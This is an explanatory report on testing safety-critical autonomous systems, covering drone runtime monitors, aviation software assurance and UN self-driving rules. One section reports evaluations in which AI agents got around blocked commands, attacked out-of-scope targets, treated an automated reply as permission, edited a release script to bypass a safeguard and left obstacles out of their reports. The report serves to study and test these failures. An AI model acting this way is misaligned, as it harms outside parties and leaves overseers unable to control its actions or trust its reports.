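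Testing 20 kinds of fault in 10 phases of flight, at three durations each, takes 600 tests. If two faults can occur together, the 190 possible pairs add 5,700 tests, and testers would have to run most of these in simulation. Testers also inject only the faults they think of.

### A monitor outside the controller

Testers can't try every command that a learned pilot might give to its motors. Engineers can make this less important by adding a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that watches the system in operation and overrides it when a limit is about to be broken. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

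- an advanced controller, which does the job and which nobody has to trust (here, the learned pilot);
- a simple backup controller, which does little more than keep the system safe, for example by stopping the climb and hovering;
- decision logic, which leaves the advanced controller in charge only while the backup could still prevent a breach.

A monitor that waits until the drone reaches 120 metres acts too late. It has to switch while the backup still has room to stop, so the learned pilot may stay in charge only while

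h + v² / (2a) + m ≤ 120.

Here h is the measured height, v is the climbing speed, a is the braking that the backup can guarantee, and m is a margin for measurement errors and the delay between checks. Suppose a is 2 metres per second squared and m is 6 metres. If the drone is climbing at 5 metres a second, the monitor takes over when the measured height passes 107.75 metres. At 1 metre a second, it takes over above 113.75 metres.

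An engineer can prove that this works without knowing anything about the learned pilot. At each check, either the condition holds and the drone has room to stop, or the backup takes over while there is still enough room. The proof covers every command the pilot could give because it assumes only that the drone can climb no faster than its motors allow. It involves two measurements and one comparison, whereas a proof about the pilot would have to deal with millions of parameters and everything the camera might see. The engineer also has to define only the ceiling, not good flying.

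Testers still need to check the backup and the numbers in the formula. If the drone can brake at only 1 metre per second squared in a strong updraught, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, and a proof that assumes 2 metres per second squared does not apply.

Testing the monitor is also easier than testing the pilot. Testers can replace the pilot with a program that always commands full climb, then check whether the aircraft stays below the ceiling. They should also count how often the monitor takes over on normal flights, because needless takeovers are its equivalent of false refusals. A large margin below the ceiling makes a breach less likely but keeps the aircraft from using the top of its permitted range.

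ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, sets out this approach under the name run-time assurance. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. Geofencing applies the same idea to position by comparing the drone's location with a stored map and stopping the drone before it reaches the boundary. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that can slow by 3 metres per second each second needs 37.5 metres to stop.

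Flight-envelope protection similarly limits quantities such as bank angle and the angle at which the wing meets the air. The Airbus A320 airliner has had it since entering service in 1988. In normal operation, its computers prevent the pilots, whose behaviour nobody can verify, from banking beyond 67 degrees, however far they push the stick.

### How a monitor can fail

The proof holds only if the measurements are right. In October 2008, on Qantas Flight 72, one of the three air-data units of an Airbus A330 began sending false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down in response to a danger that did not exist, injuring more than 100 people. The computers normally compared the three units and discarded any value that disagreed with the others, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that this protection could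 fail when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Fault injection could have revealed the weakness only if testers had tried that spacing.

If the drone's learned pilot and its monitor read the same altimeter, an error in the altimeter will cause errors in both. Separate sensors reduce this risk, though two sensors of the same model may freeze in the same cloud.

The stored limit can be wrong as well. If a hospital opens a helicopter pad after the maker loads the map, the geofence will still permit flights over the pad, and a tester who checks the drone's track against the same map will record a pass.

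There may also be no safe action left by the time the monitor intervenes. Suppose the drone flies level at 100 metres over a plateau and reaches a cliff 50 metres high. As it crosses the edge, its height above the ground jumps to 150 metres. The formula above held until then, and braking afterwards cannot help. To stay within its limit, the drone must be down to 70 metres at the edge. Sinking at 5 metres a second, it needs six seconds to get there, so at a forward speed of 15 metres a second it must start descending 90 metres before the cliff. The monitor therefore needs a map of the terrain, and the proof now depends on that map.

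In other cases, every available action breaks some limit. A drone that loses a motor over a motorway may be unable to stay up or land safely. Designers can deal with this only in advance, for example by keeping the drone away from motorways.

### Scope tests of AI agents

People usually describe the limits of a software agent built on a language model in ordinary language, not as measurable quantities such as altitude. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these practices do not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature, including claims about constraints that software enforces while the agent runs.

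Some of these constraints, such as a spending cap or a computer with no internet connection, can be as simple as the drone's ceiling. Others require judgement. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can have a second AI model review certain commands and block unsafe ones. This puts a monitor outside the controller, as in Simplex, but the monitor is also a learned system, so an engineer can't verify it by reading a few lines of code.

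OpenAI therefore also tests what its models do when they are blocked. In one test, each run begins just after the reviewing model has blocked a command, and the agent fails if it retries something similar or works around the block. In another, the agent meets a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" message. A third gives the agent an extremely hard security exercise and plants an easier target outside its assigned task.

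The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a different test, based on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. AISI put agents in a simulated security exercise where earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available. It then checked whether they would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against a target outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results AISI published on 28 September.

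| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: blocked command | Retrying or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: warning | Seeking another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: planted target | Attacking it | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: simulated internet | Completing an attack outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

An older model, GPT-5.5, completed no attacks in AISI's test. All these figures describe models without their usual safeguards, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The models could not reach any live system.

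Astra looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests and more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be right, because an agent that respects one kind of boundary may ignore another. OpenAI built the tests that use blocked commands and warnings after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have been trained on them. But the company warns that the planted-target test covers only two services in one unusual kind of exercise, and that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

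Violations also differ between model families. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of their test environment. A tester who looked for only one of these kinds of cheating would have overrated one family.

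The wording of the limit makes a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's report, gives AISI's results for Astra under two sets of instructions. Astra showed the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 0.4 per cent is best compared only with the 12 per cent, because the 29.2 per cent probably comes from a different set of runs. Much of the measured failure therefore involved crossing a limit that the instructions had not stated, though the two cases under the more explicit instructions are harder to excuse.

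AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the live internet connection, and AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

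Unclear instructions can't fully explain the simulated attacks. In a subset of runs chosen as likelier to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered scope in its written reasoning every time, but often went ahead anyway. It also frequently asked the user for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because Astra also attacked most often, a test that gave credit for asking permission would have ranked the three models in the wrong order.

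AISI says the main limitation of its results is that the test was a simulation, and Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of this. The test was also designed to provoke failures, so the 29.2 per cent figure does not estimate how often Astra exceeds its scope in ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged Astra in 34 tasks (0.063 per cent) and Sol in 73 (0.135 per cent). In one flagged task, Astra edited a release script to add an exception to a safeguard that allowed software releases only from the main version of the code.

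Later in September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its makers and users intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This matters for any test whose oracle relies on the agent's own account. An agent that gets round a barrier and reports only that the job is done gives the same report as one that never met a barrier, so the tester needs an independent record of every action.

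OpenAI also adjusted when its new models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that the models had become less resistant to prompts designed to bypass their refusals. Preventing false acceptances can add false refusals, so testers have to measure both again after each adjustment.

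## How are self-driving cars approved?

In the European Union and Japan, a public authority must approve a new car model before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. In the United States and Canada, makers certify their own models, and the authorities step in afterwards if something is wrong. Both groups of countries negotiate technical rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. Its first regulation for cars that drive themselves, from 2020, set numerical limits for particular manoeuvres. The rules it adopted in June 2026 depend mainly on a safety argument that the maker must write and defend.

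### Tests for a traffic jam

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane on a motorway and control its speed. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, enough for a traffic jam, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 from January 2023.

Testers can check several of the original requirements with ordinary measuring equipment:

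- At 60 kilometres an hour, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres (1.6 seconds) behind the vehicle in front.
- If a pedestrian crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres an hour, the car must not hit them at any speed the system allows.
- If the person ignores a request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car, unless there is a severe failure.

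The rule for a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane is more elaborate. The car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and if

T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, in metres per second, and T is the number of seconds until they would collide if neither changed speed. Testers measure both just after the other vehicle's front wheel crosses the lane marking. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. Multiplying both sides by v gives the smallest gap the rule covers. This gap is the distance closed during the delay plus v² / (2a), the same formula that gave the drone's margin below its ceiling.

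Suppose the car is closing on another vehicle at 20 kilometres an hour (5.56 metres a second) when that vehicle cuts in. The car must avoid a collision only if T, the time to collision, is more than 0.81 seconds, which at this speed means a gap of more than 4.5 metres. The car therefore fails if it hits a vehicle that cuts in 5 metres ahead, but it may hit one that cuts in 4 metres ahead and still comply.

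The test oracle is simple because a program can decide these cases from recorded distances and speeds. Even in 2020, though, the forum required more than manoeuvre tests. Regulation 157 also requires the authority to examine the manufacturer's safety analysis and internal processes.

Motorway driving involves relatively few kinds of event. A driverless taxi in a city must also handle junctions, cyclists, roadworks and police hand signals, and these vary between cities. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, a presentation published by the International Telecommunication Union, judged it infeasible to write track tests into regulation for every combination of driving system and operational design domain (ODD). Regulators would have to update the tests continuously. Balcombe expected manufacturers to assess most driving in simulation instead, using scenarios drawn from crash data, risk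 analysis and systematic variation of conditions.

The EU set type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. It kept performance requirements and tests but, according to the preamble on EUR-Lex, considered these systems too complex to assess by tests alone. It also required makers to supply documents showing that the system was free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

### What the 2026 rules require

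On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which contain the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, including those that need a person ready to take over (Level 3 on the industry's scale) and those that don't (Levels 4 and 5). Regulation 185 applies to cars, vans, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

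When the drafts came before the forum in March, Japan's representative explained that they relied more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports his explanation on its page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The safety management system is the set of procedures by which a maker finds hazards, trains its staff, controls changes and responds to incidents. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, report that it must be audited and cover the driving system's whole life. They expect the obligations to reach suppliers and software developers too. Authorities audit the organisation because they see only a few versions of the software and a few of the maker's decisions, while the same procedures produce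 every version and decision.

Such an audit can amount to checking paperwork. In July 2026, experts working on the guidance document for the new rules considered a proposal to delete the expectation that makers actively develop and maintain staff competence. The replacement text, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, focuses on whether makers have and maintain training plans. A companion proposal removed the word "effective" from a passage on communication channels. These changes may make the guidance easier to apply consistently, since an auditor can more easily confirm that a plan exists than that it works, but they also make a pass less informative.

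The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Its evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Makers can run far more situations in simulation than on a track, but a simulated result counts only if the simulator resembles the world closely enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance from May with a framework for judging whether a simulator is credible. Regulators can leave the choice of simulator to the maker, then ask it to run the same manoeuvre in simulation and on a track and explain any differences.

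The draft guidance also covers confirmatory tests, in which the authority checks the maker's evidence by testing the vehicle itself. These tests have a different purpose from those in Regulation 157. The authority uses them to find out whether the safety case describes the vehicle correctly, rather than to establish from a few dozen runs that the vehicle is safe.

After release, the vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and the maker must report critical events promptly. According to Sandhu and colleagues, these events include collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications. Some events require a follow-up report within 30 days, and makers must submit safety data every year. Someone must also be able to disable the driving system remotely, and it must stay off until it is authorised again.

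Serious crashes are rare, so regulators would like warning signs that appear sooner. The European Commission tested two on recordings of human drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores may be lower for automated vehicles, which may crash for reasons unrelated to following too closely.

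### The competent and careful driver

The new rules require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But to apply it, somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done.

Under the guidance to Regulation 157, an automated system should avoid any collision that a model driver would avoid. This driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. If the two vehicles are closing at 20 kilometres an hour, the driver needs a gap of about 10 metres at the moment of noticing to avoid a collision.

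A machine can beat that model just by reacting faster. With the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15, it needs only a little over 5 metres. But a careful person might have seen that the other vehicle's lane was about to end and slowed down early enough to avoid braking hard. A model of reaction times does not account for this foresight, so a system that lacks it could look better than the human.

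The 2026 rules let each maker choose how to compare its system with a careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept that doesn't depend on any technology. Under the guidance, makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. One maker might compare its system with a driver model in thousands of simulated conflicts, and another might use crash statistics for sober, attentive drivers on similar roads. The authority then has to judge both whether the comparison is fair and whether the system performs well enough against it.

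A system can pass or fail depending on whether it is compared with careful drivers on its overall crash rate or situation by situation. Suppose it has half as many crashes per kilometre as careful drivers but sometimes hits stationary fire engines that any of them would have avoided. It would pass the first comparison and fail the second. A maker that reports only the overall rate leaves out the evidence a reviewer most needs.

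### Systems that learn

Sandhu and colleagues report that the framework assumes vehicles won't learn on the road in ways that change how they drive, and they treat this assumption as a prohibition. A maker can still use machine learning by training a neural network before approval and then fixing its parameters, so that the vehicles it sells behave like the one it tested.

Makers can also use data from the road to train a better version. According to a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the retrained system counts as a new version. It must be validated and assessed again, and it needs a controlled software update under a separate regulation, UN Regulation 156, which makes frequent retraining expensive.

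How much makers must repeat after each update is still in dispute. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system covering data, training, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid having authorities re-approve model updates. An authority would then rely on the maker's procedure for checking a new network and might never examine the network itself.

### A motorway system seeks approval

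A hypothetical Level 3 system drives on motorways at up to 110 kilometres an hour, day or night, in dry weather or rain but not in snow. Its maker applies to a European authority for approval under Regulation 185.

The maker first defines the system's operational design domain (ODD) and describes what the system does at the limits of that domain. If snow starts to fall, for example, the system prompts the person to take over. If the person doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a safer state (a "mitigated risk condition" in the rules), such as a stop on the hard shoulder. The authority audits the maker's safety management system and asks who can delay a release and what happens to reports from test drivers.

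The safety case has to argue, among much else, that the car will stop for a stationary queue in the rain. The maker submits 100,000 simulated approaches without a collision. In the simulator, the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared on a wet road, so from 110 kilometres an hour it stops in

30.6² / (2 × 6) = 78 metres.

On the track, the authority's engineers measure a braking deceleration of only 5 metres per second squared on wet asphalt. At that rate the car needs 93 metres to stop, not counting any delay before it brakes, so every simulated approach that left it less distance should have counted as a crash. More simulated runs would not have exposed the simulator's error. The maker has to correct the simulator and run the approaches again.

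The authority now chooses 20 scenarios from the safety case and tests them itself. If the maker's predictions are wrong in one scenario out of ten and the authority chooses at random, the probability of finding at least one wrong prediction is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If only one prediction in 100 is wrong, the probability falls to 18 per cent. Confirmatory tests therefore usually expose a generally unreliable safety case but often miss an isolated fault. The authority can improve its chances by choosing scenarios where the safety case looks weak, such as a motorcycle cutting in at dusk.

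The handover to the person is harder to judge. Regulation 157 sets a ten-second minimum, while the new rules refer to the time available for transition and to whether the person is "suitably engaged". In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland and several partners proposed that a suitably engaged person must be able to reach the controls and must have responded appropriately to the request. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they also warned that one paragraph could seem to require the system to begin handing over whenever the person asks, even if that person isn't available to drive. Until the forum settles such points, two competent authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car.

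Suppose the authority grants approval. A month later, one car drives into a snow shower and continues for two kilometres without prompting the person to take over. The maker must report that the car left its ODD, find the cause and, if necessary, follow up within 30 days. The maker finds that the camera system had classified wet snow as rain, and retrains the network. The repaired system is a new version, so the maker must revise the safety case and show that the repair made nothing else worse.

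### Approval, self-certification and China's standard

The approval in this example would be valid in many other countries, because Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition. This regulation gives national lawmakers a common technical text, and car makers have to follow it only in countries that have written it into law.

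| Market | Who decides before sale | Effect of the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Japan | A public authority | Regulation 185 becomes a basis for type approval |
| United States | The maker, under federal standards | The regulator considers whether to adopt any of Regulation 26 |
| Canada | The maker, under national standards | The government plans to bring the rules into national standards |
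| China | National rules apply | A mandatory standard will build on Regulation 26 and add detail |

Mutual recognition saves makers from repeating the process in every country, but it makes each country depend on the judgement of others. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities would also apply to those that merely receive an approval granted elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country with many skilled engineers may therefore have to accept a safety case that a less experienced authority reviewed.

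In the United States, manufacturers do not need federal approval of a safety case before selling a self-driving car, although some states require permits for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and it can investigate defects and force recalls. Some of these standards assume that a car has a human driver. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it plans to adapt the rules on lighting, windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear selection to vehicles without manual controls. In the meantime, it has given the robotaxi company Zoox an exemption for its purpose-built vehicles. A car with a conventional steering wheel and pedals does not need such an exemption, even if software does all the driving.

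The new UN rules don't change this by themselves. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the text, and must give the forum its reasons in writing if it finds it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and management systems, and will take comments until at least July 2027. An American maker could then choose to write the kind of safety case that a European authority would demand, but no authority would have to review it.

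Canada also uses self-certification. According to Sandhu and colleagues, its transport ministry consulted the public in spring 2026 and has signalled that it will add the new rules to the national standards. Manufacturers would then have to meet the rules but would still certify their own compliance.

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standards will also strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse. A manufacturer whose safety case satisfies a European authority could therefore still need further evidence for the Chinese market.

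### When the rules take effect

Press reports in the summer of 2026 gave conflicting dates for when the UNECE's global rules on self-driving cars would enter into force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported that this was expected in about one month. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, quoted a UN official who expected it in January 2027.

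The official was right about Regulation 185. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force when that period ends, which should be about 30 January 2027. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it. An individual country can also opt out by objecting or by giving notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

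Global Technical Regulation 26 took a shorter route. The parties entered it in the official registry on 24 June, the day of the vote, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Sandhu and colleagues expected it to enter into force about a month after formal notification, which may explain the earlier date in the press. The date that matters to manufacturers is when their own country turns the text into law.

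### Fewer fixed tests

The first practical argument for the new approach is the variety of vehicles. A test list that suits motorway cars is of little use for testing a delivery van in a city centre, and a list long enough for both would be out of date before the forum could agree on it. Makers can also tune a system to a published list. If every test includes a vehicle cutting in 5 metres ahead, passing is weaker evidence that the system can handle a motorcycle doing the same. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research there, welcomes rules that don't favour one technology or use. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers.

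A safety case also lets a reviewer ask why a system should work in situations that nobody tested. The maker of the motorway system had to explain its assumption about wet roads, and the explanation turned out to be wrong. The same car would have passed a fixed list of tests that covered only dry roads.

The argument against relying on safety cases is that they may not expose a car's faults as clearly as a numerical test can. When a car hits a pedestrian target, the maker can't easily explain the result away. A safety case may run to thousands of pages, and the maker chooses the benchmark, designs most of the tests and knows the system far better than the reviewer. The reviewer therefore needs enough skill to notice what is missing and enough independence to refuse approval.

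The new rules don't seem ready for this role. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper, Britain asked whether the forum should align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. The guidance meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently isn't due for a vote until March 2027. If the regulation takes effect in January as planned, authorities will have only a draft when the first applications arrive.

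Japan raised a deeper problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding where to steer. Authorities can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, may be unable to reproduce a failure and may not find its cause after an accident. In the safety case for a conventional system, the maker can argue separately that the car detects a cyclist and that it then leaves enough room. The maker of an end-to-end system loses much of that structure and has to rely more on test results, for which the authority has given up most of its fixed criteria.

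Regulators can use both a safety case and a fixed list of tests. A short set of public tests with numerical limits, such as the pedestrian crossing and the cut-in, would cheaply catch plainly inadequate systems and give every authority the same minimum standard. The safety case, confirmatory tests and monitoring could cover the rest. The EU still sets specific requirements for some narrow functions. In March 2026, according to EUR-Lex, it added a separate annex of technical specifications for automated valet parking, where a car moves slowly through a space that engineers can describe fairly completely.

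## How do aviation, medicine and the armed forces combine tests with other evidence?

Makers of airliner software have much less choice of evidence than car makers, who can largely decide what to include in a safety case. Airliner software makers normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. American and European authorities accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. The standard requires other evidence as well as tests, and includes a method for judging whether engineers have run enough tests. Medical regulators and armed forces have less settled methods, but they have had to deal more directly with systems that change after approval.

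### One failure in a billion hours

Before anyone writes the software, engineers list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect. The grade determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and how much evidence the function's software needs.

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
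|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No measure of code required |
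| None | No limit | E | 0 | No measure of code required |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents were caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share: 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per hour.

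Engineers can often calculate whether hardware meets this limit. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing the aircraft is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10 per hour, a tenth of the limit.

The same calculation doesn't work for software. A program doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day. Two computers running the same program make the same error on the same input, so the second doesn't protect against it. A maker also can't confirm the figure by testing before release, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

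DO-178C therefore attaches no failure rate to any of its levels. A Level A program has met all 71 objectives, but nobody has measured whether it fails less than once in a billion hours, or shown that meeting the objectives produces such a rate. The argument for the method is mostly its record. Airliners have flown for decades on software developed this way, and investigators have very rarely traced a fatal accident to a coding error. However, the standard takes the aircraft maker's software requirements as its starting point, and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the fault lay in those requirements.

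### From a requirement to a line of code

If authorities applied DO-178C to the parcel drone, the code that enforces the 120-metre ceiling might well be Level A, because a drone above the ceiling could hit a helicopter. The code that texts customers an arrival time would probably be Level E. The ceiling code would need months of evidence and the texting code none, even if each took only an afternoon to write. Level A also requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

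The objectives cover planning, design, reviews of the code and control of versions as well as testing. Many of them depend on traceability, a record that connects each requirement to everything that follows from it. For the ceiling, the record might run like this:

- System requirement: the drone shall not fly higher than 120 metres above the ground beneath it.
- High-level software requirement: the software shall limit the target height to 120 metres.
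- Low-level requirement: if the requested height is above 120, set the target to 120; otherwise, set it to the requested height.
- Code: the lines that make this comparison.
- Tests: requests for 119, 120 and 121 metres, and abnormal ones such as −40, each with its expected result.

Engineers follow the record from each requirement down to its tests to find requirements that have no test, and from the code back up to the requirements to find lines that serve none of them.

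Testers must derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code. A tester who read the code first might copy its mistakes. For example, if the programmer had typed a limit of 210 metres instead of 120, that tester could conclude that a request for 200 metres should succeed, and the drone would pass.

### Four tests for three conditions

Engineers measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single yes-or-no question in the code, and a decision combines conditions with words such as "and" and "or". Full coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay the same.

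Suppose the drone may take off if the sender is on the command list and either the battery is more than half full or the trip is shorter than a kilometre. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | Listed sender | Battery above half | Trip under 1 km | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Take off |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
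| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Take off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the sender, and their results differ, so the sender affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the battery, and tests 3 and 4 for the length of the trip. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n. For 20 conditions, the minimum is 21 tests instead of more than a million.

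The weaker measures miss more errors. Level B requires each decision to come out both true and false, and tests 1 and 2 achieve that. If the programmer had reversed the last comparison, the software would treat long trips as short and short ones as long. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, because trip length makes no difference when the battery is full. Test 3 would fail, because the drone would take off on a long trip with a low battery.

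MC/DC can miss errors too. A programmer might read "either the battery or the distance" as "one but not both". The drone would then refuse a short trip for a listed customer when its battery is full, but all four tests would still pass because none of them combines a full battery with a short trip.

Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. If the programmer forgot the battery and the distance, the decision would have only one condition, and tests 1 and 2 would give it full MC/DC. Traceability exposes the omission because the requirement includes the battery, so it must have a test in which a low battery leads to a refusal, and the drone fails that test. DO-178C uses coverage to check the requirement-based tests, never to replace them.

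### Code that no requirement explains

Suppose that after every test has passed, the coverage tool lists ten lines that never ran. They raise the ceiling to 150 metres when the drone receives a certain maintenance code. There are four possible explanations, each with its own remedy:

- The testers missed a case, so they add a test.
- The function is legitimate but nobody wrote it down, so the engineers add a requirement and then test it.
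- The lines serve no purpose, so the programmers remove them.
- The lines belong to another version of the drone, so the maker must show that nothing can switch them on by accident in this one.

A tester who saw only inputs and outputs would have to guess the maintenance code to discover this function. The W-method had the same weakness with the launch lock, because a suite of short tests could miss a fault that makes the lock fail after twenty refusals in a row. That fault needs a line of code that runs when the count reaches twenty, and the coverage tool would report that the tests never ran it. White-box access therefore removes much of the guesswork about hidden states, at least in ordinary code.

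Running a line of code once doesn't show that it works for every value. If the drone's software divides by the difference between the wind speed and 10, a test at 5 metres a second runs the line and passes, but at exactly 10 the program divides by zero. Either reviewers have to find such faults by reading the code, or testers have to choose a value that triggers them.

Measuring code coverage has almost no benefit for neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it does this for every picture, so one photograph of an empty lawn can exercise nearly every line. A second network that failed to detect children in red coats could use the same code with different parameters. Its coverage report would be identical, with no unexecuted line to indicate the fault.

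Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many of the network's artificial neurons become active during the tests. But a neuron seldom corresponds to any requirement, so an engineer who finds an inactive one can't tell what test is missing or whether anything is wrong. In their review of military testing, Richard and colleagues describe such measures as imperfect and hard to interpret.

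### Europe's plans for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed replacing the trace from requirement to code with checks on data and training, which it calls learning assurance. The maker must define the operational design domain of the learned component, show that the data represent that domain, and keep the final test data separate from the training data. Engineers then verify the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs.

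For the network that inspects gardens, engineers might list five heights of the sun, four seasons and six kinds of surface, which makes 120 combinations. A collection of 60,000 pictures has an average of 500 for each combination, but it may contain none of a snowy wooden deck in low sun. Counting the pictures for each combination reveals that gap, but it reveals the problem with red coats only if someone thought to list the colour of clothing. With a coverage tool, engineers can find an unexplained line of code even if nobody anticipated it.

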